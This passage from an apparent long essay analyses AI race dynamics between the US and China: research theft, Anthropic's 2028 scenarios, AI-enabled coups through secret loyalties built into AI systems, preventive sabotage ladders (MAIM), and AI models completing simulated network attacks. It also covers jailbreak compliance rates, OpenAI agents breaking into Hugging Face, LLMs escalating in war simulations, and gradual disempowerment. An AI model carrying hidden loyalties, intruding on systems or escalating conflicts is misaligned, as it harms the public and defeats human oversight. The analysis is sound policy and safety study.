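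Theft can erase a lead more suddenly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files on AI computing over about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. Someone who steals a model's parameters gets only that model and needs a lot of chips to use it widely. Stolen research methods can also help the thief build the next model.

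Experienced researchers who change companies also take their knowledge with them, usually legally, including which experiments failed. A company can protect its models' parameters by securing its servers, but that doesn't stop this knowledge from spreading. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, and so did the founders of Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI commercially by mid-2026.

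### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

A May 2026 essay by Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because powerful AI would let authoritarian governments automate surveillance and repression. The need for people to carry out orders has always limited such governments, and AI could remove that limit. The essay describes two possible worlds in 2028.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, curbed distillation and promoted American AI abroad. Its models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. This gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules. Better cyber defenses and a strong economy attract allies and talent, which strengthen the lead further. The United States also gains leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI safety.

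In the second scenario, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure around the world, and cheap Chinese data centers and models spread through poorer countries. Authoritarian governments help write the rules. Companies in both countries feel more pressure to release models without proper safety measures.

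Neither scenario includes a decisive advantage. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The essay is strongest on why it matters who leads. For example, it reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

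Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so the policies it recommends would also help its business. A bigger problem is that the first scenario still has several leading companies, even though all of them are American. A company two years ahead of China but two months ahead of OpenAI would be under much the same pressure to hurry, so its lead over China would give it little breathing room.

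### Winning and still losing

A country can finish ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced. Mateusz argues that people who want the United States to race for a decisive advantage rely on four claims and usually defend only the last:

- AI could give a superpower such an advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have it first.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
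- Trying is still the best choice after other countries respond.

If the third claim is false, the United States might become strong enough to win a war with China but only with heavy losses, so it still could not dictate terms. It would have spent resources on the race and would face a frightened rival with much better weapons. Mateusz compares this to the Cold War, with proxy wars, shows of force and a constant risk of escalation. A large lead could also tempt China to attack before it was too late.

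Even if China would race anyway, as advocates of racing argue, that doesn't justify trying to dominate. A government that fears falling behind can try to keep up, protect its networks and make sure it could retaliate after an attack, without seeking the power to dictate terms to everyone else.

### Power inside the winning country

People who control the winner's AI could also use it against their own country. Today, someone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and many may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways, even in established democracies.

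A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could also build *secret loyalties* into military robots used by several branches of the armed forces, so that the robots pass every security test and later obey that person. Or a few executives or officials with exclusive access to the strongest models could use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop the group.

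Racing affects each danger in both directions:

| Danger | How racing raises it | How racing lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Armies automate before anyone has settled who may command the systems | Governments can buy from several suppliers, so one loyal system does not control everything |
| Secret loyalties | Developers have less time for audits, and fewer people see how AI trains its successors | Competitors have a reason to inspect one another's models and expose faults |
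| Exclusive access | Companies keep their best models internal to protect their secrets | Rivals soon have similar models, and the need for revenue pushes companies to release theirs |

The protections in the right-hand column weaken as one company pulls ahead, or if a government merges its companies into a single national project to beat a foreign rival. A large lead leaves more time for safety than a close race does, but it also makes a coup easier. The first of Anthropic's scenarios is therefore less reassuring than it looks, unless several independent institutions can check how the leaders use their AI.

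Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving more than one group access to frontier models, and setting rules that stop AI from helping anyone seize power. AI could not be completely obedient under such rules, since a system that does whatever its owner says will also help its owner stage a coup. A government in a hurry may not accept a system that can refuse, just as the Trump administration did not accept Anthropic's limits on how it could use Claude.

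## Sabotage, crisis and war between rivals

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act first. It could sabotage the rival's AI project, bomb its data centers or start a wider war. Strategists call such an attack *preventive* because the attacker is trying to stop a threat that may arise later, while the attacker is still strong enough to stop it.

At least one American analyst has argued that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centers if China came close to AGI first. Data centers have also become targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its conflict with the United States.

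### When attacking first pays

An attack is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of defeat, multiplied by the harm from defeat, exceeds the expected harm from retaliation. In the invented example below, defeat does the trailing country 100 units of harm. If its rival is close to a decisive advantage, the trailing country has a 50% chance of defeat if it does nothing, 40% if it sabotages the rival's computers and 25% if it bombs the rival's data centers. It expects retaliation to do 1 unit of harm after sabotage and 20 after bombing. If the rival is not close, an attack achieves nothing but still provokes retaliation.

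| Chance that the rival is close | Net gain from sabotage | Net gain from bombing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −17.5 |
| 50% | 4 | −7.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 2.5 |

Bombing is worthwhile for the trailing country only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival is close, while sabotage is worthwhile once it is more than 10% sure. Uncertainty about a rival's progress therefore discourages bombing but does little to discourage sabotage. It also makes false alarms dangerous, since one convincing but mistaken report could raise a government's confidence from 50% to 90%, past the threshold for bombing.

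As long as sabotage works, it is the better choice in every row. But if the rival secured its computers so well that sabotage achieved nothing, a country that was 90% sure would turn to bombing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles is left.

American officials faced a similar choice in 1964, when China was about to test its first nuclear bomb. They considered attacking the Chinese nuclear program, but a State Department study had found that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested the bomb that October. A government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's superintelligence would consider that outcome much worse than American officials considered a Chinese bomb.

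In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This makes sense if the country with the monopoly is already strong enough to worry less about retaliation.

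The newsletter Import AI concludes from this research that explaining powerful AI to leaders could increase the danger of war, because war becomes more likely if they believe in the technology. It adds that keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, because they would have no time to prepare.

### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

A leading country could lower the risk of attack by convincing its rivals that it would not use its AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. In the paper's model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. Its rival must decide whether to attack before the United States gains a decisive advantage.

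In this model, a promise of restraint works only if breaking it would hurt an aggressive United States more than domination would benefit it. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, because a country that dominates the world needs others' trust less. Spending money in advance to show good intentions doesn't work either, since an aggressive country would gladly spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. Even a sincere promise may not last, because a later president could abandon it, or power could change the president who made it.

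Patell and Guest consider stronger guarantees, such as weapons that stay locked unless someone attacks their owner or military data centers that lose power automatically if their owner strikes first. The United States could still secretly build replacements without the locks, so its rivals would also need a way to check for them.

Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent bombing. In the example above, suppose reassurance lowers the chance of defeat by a nearby rival from 50% to 30%, and bombing still cuts that chance in half. The trailing country then gains at most 15 from bombing and loses 20, so bombing is never worthwhile, however sure the country is about its rival's progress. Patell and Guest argue that real governments would have many doubts. They might not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, or whether it would last.

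### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace relies on threats instead of reassurance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) introduced it as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War" had appeared a few weeks earlier.

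Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to wreck the project. Their responses would form a ladder:

1. They spy on the project to learn how far it has come.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. They openly attack its data centers or power supply with cyberattacks.
4. They destroy data centers by physical force, as a last resort.

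Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance because AI projects are easy to disrupt. A government has little reason to spend a fortune on a project that its rivals can ruin, especially if trying might provoke an attack. To keep a clash from spreading, they recommend explaining the escalation ladder to rivals in advance, building data centers far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

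States already use the lower steps of escalation against targets other than AI projects. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. In 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water and communications networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

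### Would the threat work?

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how far the other's AI development has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Defenders of MAIM can reply that hackers and informants inside a company could reveal much more than satellites. That is plausible, but a government that depends on a few informants could suddenly lose its information about a rival's project and might then assume the worst.

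Even with perfect information, a state would have to decide when to attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* calls MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Full automation of AI research is hard to use as a red line because developers approach it gradually. In August 2026, it was hard to tell even with Anthropic's own data whether the company had doubled its pace of progress, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it much harder.

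Some ambiguity can help deterrence, because a cautious government stays well away from a line it can't locate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union never knew exactly which move in Europe would bring a nuclear response, but it could avoid the danger by leaving its troops where they were. AI companies improve their models every month, so a country could cross its rival's line just by letting its companies continue their usual work.

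MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop progress. A developer can keep copies of its models in several places, and its researchers will remember what they have learned. Many 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, 40,000 chips could train such a model in a month, using perhaps a tenth of a gigawatt or less. An attacker might therefore have to find and destroy dozens of sites instead of a few giant ones.

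An attack can also push a project into secrecy. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that this led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons program. A defender of MAIM can answer that scattered sites slow research and that the delay is worthwhile. But the delay is useful only if governments use the time, for example to reach an agreement.

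A limited attack can lead to a larger war. Companies train AI models in the same kinds of data centers that banks, hospitals and militaries rely on. A government that loses several data centers in one night may not know whether the attacker wants to stop a training run or is beginning a war. It also has to respond quickly if it expects more attacks.

Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI endangered their survival. They argue that the right measures could turn these threats into more stable deterrence. This is a good argument for agreeing on ways to limit escalation, even for people who doubt that MAIM will prevent a bid for dominance, but it does not show that the threats would be credible or that both sides would read them correctly.

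The policy research organization RAND has published an alternative called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. These ideas conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

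### How far AI hacking has come

AI could make the second and third steps of the ladder much easier. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

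| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy before 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

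The test was easier for the models in some ways, because AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. AISI still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Zero Energy simulates the office network of a research company, so the results don't show that AI could shut down a guarded data center or a missile force.

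When cyberattacks cost little, more countries and groups can attempt sabotage, and it is harder to tell who is responsible. AI can also find and fix software flaws, so the advantage may pass back to defenders. Governments would then be safer from hackers, but one frightened by a rival's AI progress would have fewer ways to stop it short of bombing.

### Taiwan and its chip factories

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons and might fight to defend it. The dispute dates from 1949, but competition over AI could change what each side expects to gain or lose from a war.

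A war over Taiwan would probably stop the island's chip factories, through bombing, a blockade or a loss of foreign machines and materials. The prospect of losing these chips deters China as long as Chinese companies need them too. American export controls weaken this deterrent by cutting Chinese developers off from the best chips. Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, but Nvidia depends heavily on Taiwan, so stopping the factories would remove most of the American advantage in new chips. If Beijing thought this advantage was about to become decisive, it would have a reason to act soon.

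Beijing has good reasons to wait. China still buys many Taiwanese chips for other products, and a war could ruin its trade and bring it into direct conflict with the United States. American companies could also keep using the chips already in their data centers, so an attack would not erase their lead for some time. The pressure to attack is greatest if Beijing expects one side to gain a decisive advantage within a few years and believes chips will determine which side does.

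New chip factories in the United States would reduce the damage from a war over Taiwan. They could also make the United States less willing to defend the island, and so make an attack more tempting.

### Weapons and agents that act too soon

Armies that fear falling behind may deploy AI before testing it properly. An older automated system shows what can go wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. These mistakes did not start a war because the victims were on the same side, but a similar error involving a Chinese aircraft near Taiwan might.

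People can catch machines' errors only if they have time. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. If each side gives more decisions to machines to keep up with its rival's, people like Petrov will have less time to think.

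Governments can also mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide how to respond before even OpenAI knew the cause, and it might well have blamed Washington. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

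### What players do in simulated crises

RAND has run exercises that simulate advising the US government during an AI crisis. In one, described in *Infinite Potential*, players acted as the president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. They diagnosed the problem and recommended a response, but found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

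*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that in a separate exercise, Two Moonshots, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the reasoning behind preventive attacks, since a belief in a decisive advantage makes waiting seem dangerous.

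These exercises help find gaps in a government's plans, but they can't show how likely war is. The players knew that nobody would die because of their advice. They also advised only the American side, so the results do not show how Chinese leaders would respond.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of a single language model control eight imaginary countries in each simulation. All five models tested sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment is mainly a reason to test current models before letting them advise anyone in a crisis.

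### Do arms races cause wars?

Political scientists have compared disputes between countries in an arms race to disputes between countries that were not. The early results disagreed sharply. Michael Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965, and Paul Diehl (1983) repeated the analysis but identified arms races and counted disputes differently.

| Study | Disputes during an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
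|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the difference came from the world wars. Wallace counted each pair of opposing countries separately, so one large war could appear in his data many times. Susan Sample later found that disputes were more likely to lead to war when both sides were building up their forces, but that this link largely disappeared after 1945. Nuclear weapons may explain the change, because they make war much more destructive for both sides.

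Even a strong correlation would not prove that arms races cause wars, since countries also arm because they expect to fight. The two Cold War superpowers ran a huge arms race without fighting each other directly, although they came close during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. AI also differs from the military forces in these studies, because private companies do most of the spending and sell most of what they build to civilians.

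Nuclear deterrence may be what has kept arms races from ending in war. If so, an AI race would be most dangerous if it seemed to threaten that deterrence, for example by making nuclear-armed submarines easy to find.

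## A long rivalry without a winner

The Cold War lasted more than 40 years, and a contest over AI could go on for decades too. The leading developers might stay within months of one another while cheap models spread everywhere, without any single disaster ending the contest. Many people would count that as success, but how good it would be depends on how quickly AI changes ordinary life and whether companies and governments still need ordinary people afterward.

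### What competition gives people

Competition makes AI cheaper for the people who use it. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, according to opsbogus' *When AI builds itself, what's left for SRE/DevOps*. Better algorithms account for most of this, so a monopolist's costs would have fallen too. But a monopolist could have kept the savings, while a developer whose customers can switch to DeepSeek has to pass many of them on. Low prices help explain why self-reported use of generative AI reached 62% in May 2026, a figure from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

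Rivals also release open versions of what a leader keeps closed. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, including possible drugs. At first, outside scientists could use it only through a website, with a daily limit and no commercial use. By the end of the year, a team at MIT had released a similar model, Boltz-1, that anyone, including drug companies, could download.

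Rival countries can still work together on major projects. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the world eradicate smallpox, and it later donated much of the vaccine. The United States paid for a large part of the campaign, and the disease was gone by 1980, before the Cold War ended. A lasting balance also protects people from having one country or company dictate terms to everyone, and it lets anyone who dislikes one supplier's rules go to another.

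*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes such a world in a scenario called "A bright winter". AI progress stalls, investors lose interest, and open models keep prices low. Doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, large companies defend themselves with AI, and by 2029 most people regard it as one more tool. The scenario assumes that progress levels off by late 2026, which has not happened, so its hopeful ending depends on people having time to adapt while the models keep improving.

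### Is adoption slow enough?

The best-known argument that they will have time is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but left people in charge of it.

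Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often treat as one. *Invention* produces new AI methods, *innovation* turns them into products, and *adoption* puts the products to use. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Factories began installing electric motors in the late 19th century, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, because companies must reorganize and workers must learn. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

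Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) have since tested the idea on software engineering, where AI is strongest and few regulations slow it down. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, they divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced only the work of writing the code. In a study of 100,000 developers that they cite, AI agents raised the number of lines of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. That is roughly how much releases would increase if writing code had taken a quarter of the work and the rest went no faster.

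In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan concedes that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. In his view, people will keep the work that nobody can specify, partly because handing it over would be too risky. The blogger theahura (2026) replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost anything and train the next model on the recordings. On this view, the whole dispute is about whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability.

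Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable, through law and professional norms, even for work that AI could do. But competition makes this choice harder. A company that checks its software less can release more of it, and if customers don't notice the difference, its more careful rivals lose business.

Their position on automated AI research has also become more cautious. The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026) announced a research organization that will, among other things, measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They still expect the pace of social change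 to depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities, but they now say institutions need "serious reforms" to keep doing their job.

They also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote in an open-ended test. AI systems have since proved major theorems, but computers can check answers in mathematics, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to be much weaker in fields where no such check exists.

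The obstacles that slow adoption do little to slow automated AI research. When Anthropic builds a better model and uses it to design the next one, it is adopting its own invention, so it doesn't have to persuade a hospital or retrain an accounting department.

### What happened to jobs in 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of adoption. Nearly 90% of people who use generative AI do so every week, but only a quarter of them use it every day, or about 16% of everyone surveyed. Surveys disagree on whether use at work is still rising. About 25% of American companies use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report.

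Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that data centers added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend over the same period. The layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. In October 2026, companies attributed only 1,200 layoffs to AI. The construction jobs won't permanently replace the lost ones, because they end when the buildings are finished and few laid-off marketers will become electricians.

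Companies may exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than money trouble. In another survey, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they were using. New York State asks companies to tick a box on their official notices if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies have reasons to avoid ticking that box and reasons to mention AI to investors, so AI probably contributes to more layoffs than the notices show and fewer than companies claim.

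Layoff counts also exclude people whom companies never hired. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. A study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% below the expected level (Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Displaced workers now need about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and over are affected most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

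The low rate of AI layoffs may not last. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers* that Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in 11, and finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Lichtenberg adds in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the bank expects one more year of little hiring and little firing. If Goldman is right, the next recession will be a better test of AI's effect on jobs than 2026 was.

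But expert predictions of mass replacement have failed before. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic has since deployed more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and now employs 55% more radiologists.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

A slow change gives institutions time to adapt, but they could adapt in ways that leave people out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence this way, without any AI system seizing power.

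Economies and governments serve people partly because people make them do so by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Being needed protects people, but they hardly notice this protection because they have never lived without it. If AI replaces people in these roles, the protection fades, and votes and boycotts also lose much of their force.

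In the economy, the process could start when one of two competing insurance companies replaces its claims staff with AI and cuts its prices. The other must do the same or lose its customers, even if its managers would rather keep their staff. As this happens in one industry after another, a smaller share of income goes to workers. Wages are now about 60% of American national income. In the invented example below, that share falls to 20% while the economy triples in size.

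| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 300 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 20% |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 60 |
| Land they can buy, if its price rises with the economy | 60 | 20 |

Workers earn exactly as much as before, and AI has probably made many goods cheaper, so they might feel better off. But their spending now guides a fifth of the economy instead of three-fifths, and companies will give them less attention. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. The last row shows how it could turn into *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. If data centers and automated factories drive up the price of land and energy, the same income buys much less of what people need.

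Wages might even rise for years before they fall, because people's work is worth more while AI can do some tasks but not the rest. So good wages in 2026 are weak evidence against the theory.

Suppose a government wants to cut spending on schools and ban a protest movement. Today it would lose by doing either. Badly educated workers earn less and so pay less tax. Strikers can stop the trains, and soldiers may refuse to act against a crowd that includes their relatives. Now suppose that AI companies pay most of the taxes, AI systems run the trains and the ministries, and drones patrol the streets. The schools would no longer pay for themselves through taxes, a strike would stop very little, and the government would not need soldiers who might refuse its orders. It might still treat its citizens well, but it would lose much less by treating them badly.

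This argument has some historical support. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Kulveit and colleagues also point to *rentier states*, which get their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

Any employer would like to save money, so even a world with a single AI developer would see some of this. But that developer could stop at a point people were happy with. In a rivalry, a company that keeps its staff loses customers, and a country that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't. Competition between states once worked in people's favor, because a government that needed a large army and a skilled workforce had to offer people something in return. If AI can do that work instead, the same competition could work against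 them.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. English textile workers smashed power looms when they thought the machines threatened their living. Similarly, a public that blames AI for layoffs may turn against it, even if companies were only using AI as an excuse.

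Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party controls the economy closely enough to restrain AI when it wants to. A "global and permanent" loss of influence, as Kulveit and colleagues put it, would have to happen in all these places.

Resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking for almost five months, because the studios needed scripts. The machine-breakers of the 1810s had less to bargain with, and their revolt soon failed. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a state with advanced AI could predict and stop unrest early. The objection is therefore a reason to think a smooth slide less likely, but also a reason for people to secure their protections soon. Jedlička thinks social conflict could cause some of the greatest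 disruption.

Governments could also tax AI companies and share the money. That would solve the income problem, but people who live on government payments have less power over the government than people whose taxes fund it. Norway is a hopeful counterexample because it became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil and still depends on its people's work and taxes.

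One skeptic, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, promised in July 2026 to support some international agreements on AI if the technology pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%. These thresholds are clear tests for a sudden upheaval but would work poorly for a gradual one. As the table above shows, an economy growing 10% a year would triple in under 12 years, and by then workers' share of it could already have shrunk a great deal.

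So far in 2026, there are fewer job openings in some occupations but no sign of a general loss of workers' bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI instead of workers or ordinary capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### The cost of cheap attacks

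Some harm is already building up. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has published the exact share, and one flaw in a widely used product can lead to many reports. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been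 targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that societies should put resilience first. But a small company or a town council may not have anyone to install security updates. Careless use of AI also creates new vulnerabilities. In one set of records from programmers who volunteered their data, code that people accepted from unsupervised AI introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

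Competition helps supply criminals with cheap models for attacks and everyone else with cheap tools for finding flaws first. The Centre for Future Generations' darker ending, "Decentralised mayhem", describes what happens if defenders are slow. A group of researchers breaks the safeguards on an open model, and uncensored versions spread. Criminals use them to hit retailers and local governments with ransomware, and people stop trusting what they read online. By the end, people are used to being constantly on guard, and small businesses have to buy protection from the industry that created the danger.

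### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of such dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

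The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years, but each rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five came out as the most severe under business as usual:

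| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing in ways that make them more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest severity, but when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, it did not make the top five. One reason may be that racing does most of its harm by making other risks worse. Adding up the percentages would be misleading for the same reason.

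The experts gave a chance of catastrophe from racing that was less than half as high when they assumed pragmatic efforts, so they seem to think people can reduce it. But the researchers didn't specify the efforts, and each expert may have imagined different ones. Slower kinds of damage looked harder to prevent. Even with such efforts, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for environmental harm.

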